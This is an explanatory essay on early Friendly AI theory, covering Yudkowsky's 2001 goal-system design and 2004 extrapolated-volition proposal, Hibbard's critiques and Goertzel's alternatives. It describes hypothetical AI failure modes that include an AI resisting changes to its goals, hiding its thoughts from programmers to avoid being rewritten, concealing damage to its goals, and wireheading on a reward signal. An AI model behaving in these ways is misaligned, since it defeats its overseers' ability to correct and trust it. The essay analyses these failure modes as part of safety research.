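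An action is not always valuable just because it leads to something that usually serves a goal. Working all summer earns money, and money usually pays for a summer holiday, but working all summer leaves no time for one. The AI therefore has to check that a subgoal serves the supergoal in the case at hand. Yudkowsky regarded a subgoal as only a belief about what leads to what, so the AI should drop it when that belief turns out to be false.

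The worst mistake, on this account, is to give the AI a supergoal that people want only as a means. His example was an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI converts the solar system into computers to find a proof, exterminating humanity. The people who asked also wanted to stay alive, but an AI whose supergoal is to solve the problem doesn't take that into account. Similarly, a traffic controller whose supergoal is fast traffic might start running over pedestrians because it has never considered that this is bad.

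A lack of foresight could cause the same catastrophe even if the AI had the right supergoal. Yudkowsky proposed checks that take little computation to decide which plans needed careful thought. Dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window needs more thought than opening a bottle of Coke, and even the mass of the matter an action affects is a useful warning. He expected an AI clever enough to dismantle the solar system to notice that this would harm people. He also expected many harmless errors to appear in the laboratory before a fatal one. The second expectation is less safe because, as he acknowledged, an immature AI might accidentally damage its own goals without anyone noticing, then become clever enough to conceal the damage.

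People often asked Yudkowsky why an AI that could rewrite itself would not simply change its goals. He answered that it would judge each possible change by its current goals. A Friendly AI would predict that unfriendly goals would lead to unfriendly actions, so it would refuse to adopt those goals. But an AI with bad goals would protect them for the same reason.

### Goals as beliefs that might be wrong

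The institute illustrated this problem in *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short article published on Ray Kurzweil's website in May. In its example, programmers give an AI in a car factory the absolute supergoal of painting cars green, and then the factory decides to make red cars. If the AI can understand and modify itself, it will resist the change, because it predicts that with the new goal it would paint fewer cars green. It will also resist any attempt to make its goals less absolute.

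The proposed solution, which Yudkowsky called external reference semantics, was for the AI to hold its supergoals as uncertain beliefs about something outside itself. If a programmer tells an AI that the sky is blue, and the next day adds that it is dark at night, the AI can revise its belief because it knows that the programmer's statement was its only reason for holding it. In the same way, the AI would regard "paint cars green" as its best information so far about what it ought to be doing. Its goal would be to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be, and a programmer's correction would help it find out.

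Yudkowsky used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much such an AI should trust its programmers. In his example, the AI starts with a 10 per cent belief that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to say so 90 per cent of the time if the idea is true, but only once in 10,000 times if it is false. When they do say so, its belief rises to 99.9 per cent. He admitted that he had made up the numbers. The result depends mainly on the very low chance of a false statement, and if that chance were 5 per cent, the AI's belief would rise only to about 67 per cent.

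The same calculation works for goals. Suppose an AI gives a 10 per cent chance to the hypothesis that its stated goal is mistaken. It expects a programmer to say so with probability 0.95 if the goal is mistaken and 0.05 if it is not. In 1,000 situations of this kind, the goal would be mistaken in 100, and the programmer would object in 95 of those. The goal would be sound in the other 900, and the programmer would object wrongly in 45. That makes 140 objections, of which 95 are justified. When the AI hears an objection, the probability that its goal is mistaken is therefore

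0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68.

The AI now has its own reason to accept correction. Suppose it gives its current goal a 32% chance of being right, and the programmer's replacement is right if the current goal is wrong. If pursuing the right goal is worth 1 and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, changing the goal has an expected value of 0.68, compared with 0.32 for keeping it. Nobody has to force the AI to accept the change or prevent it from thinking about the question.

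It is easy to break this arrangement by changing the AI's assumptions.

| Chance the AI gives beforehand that its goal is mistaken | Chance it expects of an objection if the goal is mistaken | Chance it expects of an objection if the goal is sound | Its belief that the goal is mistaken after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
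| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 0% | 95% | 5% | 0% |

An AI that thinks its programmers panic easily, as in the second row of figures, will mostly discount their objections. If it thinks they object at random, it will ignore them. An AI that is almost sure of its goal will hardly change its mind however reliable the programmers are, and one that is completely sure, as with the green cars, will never change it. Yudkowsky gave the AI another reason to comply, since it would value continued cooperation with people and could put off a disagreement until it knew more. That helps in minor disputes, but less so if the AI thinks the correction itself would do lasting harm.

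The AI can also trust people too much. If programmers object to sound goals half the time, an objection should raise the AI's belief that a goal is wrong only to about 17 per cent. An AI that wrongly assumed they did so only 5 per cent of the time would raise that belief to 68 per cent and give up a goal that was probably right. An intruder at the keyboard could exploit the same trust.

The AI would get its first estimates of the programmers' reliability from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky called this "an unfortunate circularity" but thought it tolerable, because the AI could test what they told it. He conceded that if an AI started out believing their statements were worthless, they might never be able to persuade it otherwise. He therefore insisted that programmers be honest with the AI. If they label statements 99 per cent certain and one in five turns out to be false, the AI will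 learn to read "99%" as 80 per cent, and it may then doubt them when it matters most.

The calculation also does not define "mistaken". If the AI thought that Friendliness was whatever the programmers said it was, it could satisfy them by getting them to say something convenient. An AI that treats their words as evidence has no reason to do this, because a statement obtained by pressure or trickery is poor evidence. But it still needs some idea of what their words are evidence of.

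### Shapers, anchors and the AI's own history

Yudkowsky's answer was to give the AI people's moral judgements along with the reasons behind them, which he called shapers. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the example of a belief in people's moral equality, which has a more basic liking for symmetry behind it. If programmers tell an AI that it must not deceive Alice or Bob, and it has absorbed the idea of equality, it can work out that it must not deceive Carol either. If a programmer later says that deceiving foreigners is acceptable, the AI can recognise the conflict and suspect an error, whereas an AI that only stored a list of instructions would add the exception to the list.

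Programmers do not know all their own reasons, so anchors were meant to let the AI discover and absorb principles the programmers were unaware of. The programmers' motives would also count as evidence. According to Yudkowsky, an instruction that a programmer was secretly ashamed of would conflict with what the programmers had said about good ways of making decisions, and the AI could give it less weight.

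Yudkowsky called the most general part of the scheme causal validity semantics, which the April 2001 draft had called "causal rewrite semantics". Here the AI asks how it acquired its goals, code and methods of reasoning, and whether that was a good way to acquire them. It treats a line of code only as evidence that a person once thought the line was a good idea. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer who writes a sudden craving for ice cream into the AI's code should have no more effect than one who types "I think you should have a craving for ice cream". The AI could also reject a change to a goal caused by a stray particle of radiation, because such a change carries no information about what is right. It might even find a mistake in the theory of shapers and anchors, since that too came from fallible people.

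According to the Alignment Forum's wiki, the AI would end the process by making all the principles it had absorbed consistent with one another, arriving at "normative altruism". Yudkowsky hoped the process would produce the same answer whichever programmers started it, or at least sufficient agreement.

An AI can examine its goals only by using the goals and methods it already has. Yudkowsky accepted that some of this circularity might be unavoidable, and he required that the AI approve of its whole system when judging it by its own standards. That test would expose contradictions, but a consistent system with bad goals could also pass it. The car-painting AI, for example, would approve of its own devotion to green paint. The design therefore depends on a "seed" of Friendliness that is already good enough to recognise improvements. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with this seed could correct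 any number of surface errors, but he did not show how a programmer could tell that the seed was there.

### Injunctions

A young AI could not always foresee the results of its actions, so Yudkowsky also wanted it to follow some rules of thumb, which he called injunctions. A typical one is to leave for the airport half an hour early even when nothing seems likely to go wrong, because missing the flight is much worse than being early. Such rules also help people resist temptation. He thought an AI would not have such temptations, so repeating a rule or declaring it unconditional would not make it stronger.

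Ethical injunctions are rules with no exceptions, meant for situations in which an AI that breaks the rule is more likely to be wrong than right. Yudkowsky's main example was that the AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If a young AI decides that it must hide something because the programmers would panic and rewrite it, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with the AI and the programmers would be right to panic.

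A much more intelligent AI might have good reasons to conceal something, so the rule against concealment should eventually lapse. But a young AI that thinks it has become intelligent enough to ignore the rule has probably malfunctioned. Yudkowsky suggested letting the rule lapse once the AI had greater than human intelligence plus a healthy margin of error. He thought this would probably be safe, because people overestimate themselves for evolutionary reasons and an AI would not share that bias. An ordinary programming error could still produce a large overestimate. He acknowledged that an AI that had stopped being Friendly might not care about the rule. The rule was mainly useful because a still-Friendly AI could help its programmers build safeguards against a later, faulty version of itself.

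### Wireheading

"Wireheading" is named after experiments in which electrodes stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. In AI it means that a machine pursues the signal of success instead of success itself. Some people told Yudkowsky that this was inevitable. They imagined an AI with a counter that goes up whenever it achieves a goal. The AI decides that its real purpose is to raise the counter and fills solar systems with hardware to store an ever larger number.

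He had several replies. An ordinary thought can register success, so the AI doesn't need a separate mechanism for it. If the AI confused its goal with the counter, it might just as well confuse the counter with its belief about the counter, and so on with no obvious place to stop. Most importantly, the AI chooses between futures by its present goals, so if it imagines a future version of itself that is delighted with a huge number but does nothing for anyone, it will see a breakdown that it should prevent.

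That last reply holds for an AI that cares about the world and predicts how its actions will affect it, but an AI designed to maximise the signal would see no breakdown. Yudkowsky did not deny that wireheading could happen by accident. He thought a fault was more likely to make an AI value something inside itself than some arbitrary object outside.

### Teaching the young AI

At first, the AI would not understand most of the reasons for what it was doing. The programmers might tell it that some activity would eventually lead to Friendliness and that it was too young to know why. As the AI learned more, it would test such statements and confirm or correct them. Yudkowsky wanted every such temporary aid to be something the AI would later have thought of itself, so that it would reinvent the aid even if someone deleted it. A false justification would fail this test, because the AI would eventually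 recognise it as false.

Much of the teaching would consist of the AI asking about imaginary cases and real decisions, and then about the reasons for the answers. It could disagree with a correction but follow it for the time being, noting that it was still young and could revisit the matter later. Yudkowsky regarded this as a normal part of cooperating with people and told programmers not to mistake it for rebellion.

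According to the Alignment Forum's wiki, the AI's first lessons in correction could be very simple. A programmer corrects a spelling mistake he has made, and the AI learns that what a person typed can differ from what the person meant. Later the programmer corrects a mistake in his own thinking.

The wiki also describes when each feature would become necessary. The AI should hold its goals as uncertain beliefs by the time it could resist changes to them. It would need causal validity semantics once it could imagine a crisis in its own philosophy. The whole system had to be in place if a hard takeoff was even remotely possible. The programmers could also ask the AI to postpone the takeoff while they caught up, which Yudkowsky called a "controlled ascent", but this would work only if the AI was already willing to wait.

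### Hibbard's objections and the replies

Bill Hibbard, who worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin, and had written his own book about safe AI, published a critique on 9 May 2003. He sent it to two mailing lists as *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). The web version, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), begins with a political objection about regulation, followed by technical ones.

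Hibbard complained that the institute had not defined the most important terms in the Guidelines. One recommendation depends on what is "valid" and "good", another on the "programmers' intentions", and another on what counts as "mistaken". He found no strict definitions in the book or in a separate summary of its features. The programmers or the AI would have to decide what the words meant, and a company or government could choose meanings that suited it. The objection applies to the worked example above, in which the AI uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how far to raise its belief that the goal is "mistaken" but has no definition of what would make it mistaken.

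Hibbard also objected that only a superintelligence could use the book's final definition of friendliness. To apply it, an AI would have to know most people well enough to distinguish what all human minds share, how they ordinarily vary, and what belongs to individual personality, and then work out an altruism from the first two. That would take a great deal of learning, and Hibbard said the institute had set no rigorous standard for the values that would guide the AI until then. The book does contain an interim standard, volition-based Friendliness, which the AI was to act on while it worked towards the final version. But "volition" raises the same problem of definition, as the mad citizen in *Diaspora* shows.

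His remaining technical objection was that Yudkowsky relied on Bayesian reasoning and gave learning too small a role. Hibbard thought that intelligence grows out of sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats what has brought rewards. Such a system must solve the "credit assignment problem" of working out which of its many earlier actions led to a later success. The Guidelines required an AI to model the process that had created it. Hibbard thought any adequate theory of intelligence would already include modelling the world, and that the need for a separate requirement showed the institute's theory was inadequate.

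This last objection is only partly fair. Yudkowsky had put his theory of intelligence in a separate paper, and the book includes a section on how a Bayesian system could learn from success and failure. But he never connected the goal system to a runnable learning method, so nobody could test whether an AI would acquire shapers and anchors as he described. Hibbard's preferred method also has a problem, known as wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards may come to pursue the reward signal itself. He did not discuss this problem in the critique.

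The institute replied, and a long discussion followed. According to Hibbard, one defender argued that the Guidelines were about minds that derive their own values, so the programmers did not need to specify those values. Hibbard answered that values can be derived only from other values. Yudkowsky's design supports Hibbard on this point, since it needs a seed of Friendliness to start. The defender's argument is still a reasonable reply to the demand for complete definitions at the start, provided the seed is good enough to lead to better ones.

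Goertzel suggested that much of the disagreement stemmed from different views of how quickly the Singularity would develop. This is plausible. If AI improves over decades, people can train it, observe its mistakes and refine their definitions as they go. In a hard takeoff they would have little time for this, and the structure they had built beforehand would matter far more.

### Yudkowsky's later view

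Yudkowsky warned readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That includes *Creating Friendly AI*, but because the warning is general, it does not show which parts of the design he still thought sound. In 2004 he published a new account of what a Friendly AI should aim at.

In *What is Friendly AI?* the institute estimated that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with creating the AI, but stressed that this effort was vital. The institute's later shift from building an AI to working on theory suggests that it no longer found the problem so easy.

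## Whose wishes a powerful AI should follow

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its goals as beliefs that might be mistaken, but he did not define what would make a goal mistaken. Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, wherever those wishes agree. On this view, a goal is mistaken if people improved in these ways would reject it. He first called the idea "Collective Volition".

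Yudkowsky thought that choosing a good goal was only one of three problems. He considered keeping a goal fixed while an AI rewrote itself relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing a good goal was harder, and specifying any goal at all without accidentally wiping out humanity was hardest. He feared that people would rather argue about the future an AI might create than work on the hardest problem, so he charged for such arguments on SL4, a mailing list where he set the rules. A $10 donation to the institute bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity.

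### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's main example is a man called Fred who wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who hands over box A does what Fred asked but doesn't get him the diamond. The helper could instead tell Fred about the mistake, let him look inside both boxes, or quietly move the diamond to box A.

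This Fred would choose correctly if he knew one more fact. Yudkowsky then imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, and asked what code Fred would want a Friendly AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how that education went. But some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

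Extrapolation means working out what a person would decide if they were improved in four ways. First, they would know more, as in the case of the diamond. Second, they would think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. Third, they would be more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", so the AI would have to model how they influence one another as well as how each would think alone.

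Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he did not.

Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. It differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gave no formula for weighting preferences, and the result depends on the weights. If a strong preference counts as 1 and a weak one as 0.1, the minority wins by 10 to 6, but if the weak one counts as 0.2, the majority wins by 12 to 10.

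Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement among people's wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, he thought the AI should not make people eat it today but should probably stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he thought a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

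### A procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky called any procedure for extrapolating wishes a "dynamic". The programmers write the initial dynamic, which the AI runs first to find out what humanity would want to run next. That might be a better version of the same procedure, a different AI, a constitution, or nothing. The programmers would therefore need a procedure good enough to identify a better one, but would not have to get everything right at the first attempt.

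Yudkowsky realised two days after writing the essay that he had confused this starting procedure with a permanent way of running the world. His rules about how much agreement the AI needed might suit a permanent government, but in a starting procedure they could make bad rules very hard to remove, because people would have to compromise even over whether to stop compromising. He left both versions in the text and warned that in 2005 he might abandon the whole idea.

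Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal changed where the AI would get its values. In his 2001 book, the AI was to learn them from its programmers. Under the new proposal it would study everyone alive, and the programmers would specify the question but leave the answer to humanity. He kept the idea that an AI's current goals might be wrong, and he said he could see the foundations of the new theory in his earlier work. But in a June 2006 message he told Hibbard that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the 2001 book that he would still call correct, although he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

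Yudkowsky had several reasons for leaving the answer to humanity. People have hundreds of drives, so an AI that followed ten moral principles would ignore everything its programmers had left out. He mentioned the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots keep people safe but take away their liberty. Moral opinion also changes. An American of 1800 might have written rules that protected slavery, and people today may be doing something that their descendants will find as shocking. He also thought programmers had no right to more say than anyone else.

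Yudkowsky tested this last point by imagining al-Qaeda members who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. It would be useless for them to advise an atheist programmer to implement the Qur'an, because he would refuse. The most general advice they could give him would be to distrust his present opinions and include the wishes of the whole world. Yudkowsky tried to follow the advice he would have given them.

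In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) accepted that the new theory had removed the undefined terms he had complained about in 2003, but he objected to most of the rest of it.

### Would improved people agree?

Hibbard pointed out that any prediction of the future is a range of possibilities, each with some probability, and that there might be no single collective wish that held across all of them. He found it hard to imagine the wishes converging, however powerful the AI.

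Yudkowsky had already argued that people disagree less than they appear to. Some disputes rest on different beliefs about the facts, some on poor reasoning, and some on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds, such as those between Israelis and Palestinians or Indians and Pakistanis, tend to cancel out across the world, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, add up.

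The argument is persuasive for disputes about facts. It is weaker when two people understand each other perfectly and one still values liberty above safety, because knowing more and thinking faster need not change that. Hatreds cancel out only when they are mutual and roughly equal. If most people despised a small group, its resentment would not balance their hostility, and its members would have to hope that most people wished to be less hateful.

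If humanity wanted nothing coherent, Yudkowsky thought the procedure should report that and stop, rather than have the AI force an agreement. He would let the programmers try a few other reasonable definitions of what humanity "wants", but not search through dozens until one suited them. He thought three attempts was a fair limit and described it as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since choosing one of three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

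Hibbard asked how a failed calculation would prevent other groups from building a dangerous AI in some other way. This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument that stopping would leave humanity no worse off than before, because he also held that careless researchers with ever cheaper computers already put humanity in great danger. He suggested falling back on an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, and thought that even a badly chosen procedure might be better than letting humanity perish. With either fallback, the programmers would again be choosing the values.

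### Could anyone calculate it?

Nobody could predict exactly what six billion people would think after decades of growth, but Yudkowsky thought an AI might predict a whole population's views more accurately than any one person's. It might, for example, be 99 per cent sure that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with a proposition. That could be enough for what he called "emergency first aid", a few measures that almost everyone would want. People could then decide the rest for themselves.

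The AI would have difficulty knowing how accurate its predictions were. Suppose 80 per cent of improved people would approve of a measure, and the AI predicts each person wrongly 30 per cent of the time. It will then count 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent in favour. If the AI knows its error rate, it can correct this figure to 80 per cent. If it thinks its error rate is 20 per cent, its corrected figure will be 70 per cent. The AI could not check its accuracy as a pollster does, by comparing forecasts with election results, because there are no improved people to ask.

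A related worry was that a detailed enough model of a person might be a person, whom the AI would create and then delete. Yudkowsky thought the AI could avoid this by using rougher models. He admitted that this might distort the results, especially about which simulations are conscious, and left the problem open.

### The programmers still choose

The programmers would choose how to define an improvement, how to measure coherence and whose minds to include. Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He also accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standards. He considered this acceptable as long as people would be happy with the result. His al-Qaeda example gives programmers a good reason not to favour themselves, but two careful and unselfish programmers could still choose different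 procedures.

Some readers asked why the AI should not simply follow each person's own volition. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but a dangerous first one. Humanity as a whole could later decide to give everyone complete control of their own lives, but people who started with such control would have no way to decide collectively to change the arrangement. Any mistake the programmers had made about what counts as an individual would then be permanent. For example, he argued that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that followed only the baby's wishes might help the baby become something else.

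A collective procedure carries the opposite risk, that a majority will vote to mistreat a minority. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20 per cent of people care about kindness even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, or might shut the 20 per cent out of later decisions. He called this "a real possibility". When a correspondent, Christian Rovner, said that the answer made him very uncomfortable, Yudkowsky replied that programmers who wrote in a list of rights would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that the second procedure would include a bill of rights written by humanity.

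Yudkowsky proposed a possible safeguard called a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but could not steer it. He was not sure that such a judge would be necessary, and he saw a danger in letting people today veto the future. An abolitionist in 1800, for example, might have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, so the judge would have to tell moral progress from disaster even when both seemed appalling.

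### Hibbard's proposal to learn from human happiness

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) rejected rules like Asimov's because every rule is ambiguous, and he did not want "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed instead that machines should love all humans unconditionally. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability into more intelligent machines as fixed values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

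Hibbard saw that a machine that simply maximised average happiness would be dangerous. If three people had happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, it could raise the average from 6 to 8.5 by killing the third. He wanted machines to treat people as a mother treats her children, valuing each of them and giving most attention to the one who needs it most. He also wanted the machines to place no value on their own interests.

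In his 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard replaced the plan's fixed recognition of happiness with one that the machine would keep relearning. One part of the machine would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce it. Another part would learn how to act, and its reward would be the happiness that the first part recognised. The machine would give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it would not favour brief pleasures that led to misery, and it would count unhappiness more than happiness. It might also keep counting people after they died, at the lowest possible score. In the example above, a score of 0 for the dead person would bring the average down to about 5.7, so the killing would no longer increase the machine's reward.

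### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky attacked Hibbard's approach on a mailing list in May 2003. He said that a machine trained on expressions of happiness could satisfy its goal with a drug or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

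The better-known version of the dispute began in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 article and asked whether the AI it described would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it a contradiction to suppose that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could not tell a smiley face from a human one.

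Yudkowsky's reply relied on the difference between telling two things apart and putting them in different categories. He illustrated it with a story, whose source he said he had never been able to trace, about a program that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The program had learned to tell the photographs apart by the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

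He explained the general problem in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. If images have two pixels, each black or white, there are four possible images and 16 ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. If a teacher labels three of the images, two of those ways still fit the labels, and they differ on the fourth image. For a black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and high, there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images and vastly more ways of sorting them. Which way the AI settles on depends on how it learns as well as on the examples. Hibbard would say that a molecular smiley face does not count, because he knows what he wants the AI to do, but the AI could not learn this from training examples that did not include one.

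Hibbard's better answer was that people broadly agree on what is human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do the same. He also told Yudkowsky that he no longer believed in hard-wiring and would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June 2006 that nobody would correct the young AI for making smiley faces on a large scale, because it could not yet do so, and that by the time it could, correction would come too late. In 2008 he added that the revised AI might mass-produce whatever it counted as people saying yes. He also argued that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not help, because the AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

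Yudkowsky was right that an AI may be able to tell a picture from a person and still value both. But as Hibbard repeatedly pointed out, Yudkowsky did not show that every learning system must go wrong in this way. Much depends on how quickly AI improves, as in the dispute over the 2001 book.

The objection also applies to extrapolated volition, since an AI would first have to learn what counts as a person, a wish and an improvement. Hibbard made a similar point in 2005. Yudkowsky had written that the rules would change if people screamed, but he had not explained how his AI would recognise human emotions when Hibbard's supposedly could not. Yudkowsky had said that the essay described what he wanted, not how to achieve it.

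### Goertzel's doubts about guarantees

Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, thought that both the goal and the guarantee were too ambitious. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that nobody was likely to prove that an AI would stay Friendly. Such a proof would need major advances in mathematics, an exact definition of Friendliness, and perhaps an exact description of the physical world, although physics has no complete, consistent theory. They wanted instead to make AIs "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly.

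Hibbard had reached a similar view. He told Yudkowsky in 2006 that "more likely" was about the best one could hope for. He had also argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. The theorem does not show that an AI's stability is one of those statements. A related result, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, is more troublesome because it makes it hard for an AI to verify a successor that reasons in the same way.

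Goertzel had also proposed a simpler goal in 2010, coherent aggregated volition. The AI would look for a compact and consistent set of values close to the ones people already hold, without predicting how they might improve. Goertzel and Pitt gave the example of Bob Jones, who longs to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be non-violent. Yudkowsky's AI would discount the longing because Bob would rather not have it, while Goertzel's would discount it because few other people share it. Goertzel's method is easier to calculate but offers less protection against a cruel desire that most people share. He later preferred the term "blended" volition, because people had taken the original name to mean a simple average.

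Goertzel and Pitt's nine recommendations included teaching an AI ethics through long interaction with people, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keeping the early stages of its self-improvement slow. They also favoured developing advanced AGI soon, before powerful hardware and software became so plentiful that people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead. They leaned towards open-source development, partly because outsiders could find errors and partly because they distrusted "self-appointed elite groups". Terrorists might copy the code, but Goertzel and Pitt thought such groups rarely attracted people with the necessary skills.

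This leaves out the group that worried Yudkowsky most, well-meaning researchers in a hurry. If the code is public, its developers cannot make anyone else improve it slowly. "More likely than not" is also a weak standard if failure means extinction, because even a 90 per cent chance of success leaves a one in ten chance of losing everyone. Goertzel's approach makes most sense if AI develops gradually enough for people to survive their first mistakes.

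### Who sets the values, and what happens after a mistake

| | Yudkowsky, 2004 | Hibbard, 2001–2005 | Goertzel, 2010–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the values | Humanity as it would be if improved; programmers choose the starting procedure | The public, through politics and regulation | Developers and the people who teach the AI, with a blend of existing human values as a possible goal |
| What the AI learns from | Models of people's minds | People's expressions of happiness and, from 2004, their agreement about what happiness is | Teaching, experience and interaction with people |
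| What happens if it learns wrongly | It should stop if the wishes are too chaotic; a Last Judge may refuse the outcome; a later procedure may correct errors | It keeps relearning from people | People correct it while its self-improvement is still slow, and outside developers look for faults |

All three proposals depend on someone noticing mistakes. Yudkowsky's AI would stop if its predictions were confused, but it would not stop if they were confident and wrong, so only the judge could catch that error. Hibbard's AI would learn from people's reactions, but it could also influence them. Goertzel's AI would need its teachers to notice any fault before it surpassed them.

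Hibbard was the only one of the three who treated the choice of values as mainly a political matter. He expected corporations to build machines that valued profit and governments to build machines that valued power, whatever individual researchers wanted. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (July 2005), he called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines.

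## The case against regulation and bans, and the reply

When Hibbard called for a political movement in 2005, he was opposing advice the Singularity Institute had given since 2001. The last chapter of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* compared three policies. Governments could regulate AI research. They could relinquish it, as Bill Joy had proposed. People who cared about safety could instead practise selective support, speeding up the technology they preferred rather than holding back the others. Yudkowsky recommended selective support and thought the other policies would do harm.

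Yudkowsky wanted people to compare risks rather than flee each one. An unfriendly AI was an existential risk, one that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its future, but AI was not the only source of such risks. Suppose a plan offers a 5 per cent chance of escaping all risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. Its overall risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent, but people who find every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer it to a plan that is sure to carry a 20 per cent risk. Yudkowsky thought bans on AI appealed to people for much the same reason. He still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, now because a trustworthy AI could help people control nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to reduce the danger from AI.

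### Computing power and the cost of safety

In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, and the figure was doubling every couple of years. Yudkowsky thought that the intelligence needed to build an AI started far above any human's and fell as computers got faster. Somebody would build an AI once the requirement fell to the level of the best AI project. With vast computing power, any good programmer might manage it. With a single machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, someone might do it by accident.

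He saw no reason why faster computers should make it easier to build a Friendly AI, because Friendliness depended on understanding and design. He thought that in 2001 building an AI took more genius than making one Friendly, so he hoped that anyone able to build one could also make it safe. Cheap computing, he thought, would eventually make building an AI the easier task. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive as soon as possible after computers became fast enough for any AI at all.

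This reasoning leaves out what researchers might learn during a delay. Once a theory of Friendliness exists, people who could not have invented it can still use it. Yudkowsky partly recognised this when he wrote that safety might come to depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory. A delay could therefore help if the theory advanced quickly enough, but Yudkowsky did not estimate its rate of progress.

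Yudkowsky also forecast that even a project racing for the Singularity would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If the rest of the AI took 100 programmer-years, Friendliness would add at most 10, and a rival that ignored safety would save only about 9 per cent of the total. He expected differences in funding and talent to matter more than this saving.

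He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that programmers could breed AIs by trial and error. Friendliness would then take up most of their effort, and a project that cheated would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in such a race, but not a hundred. If, for example, each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that none did would be about 60 per cent with ten projects and 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

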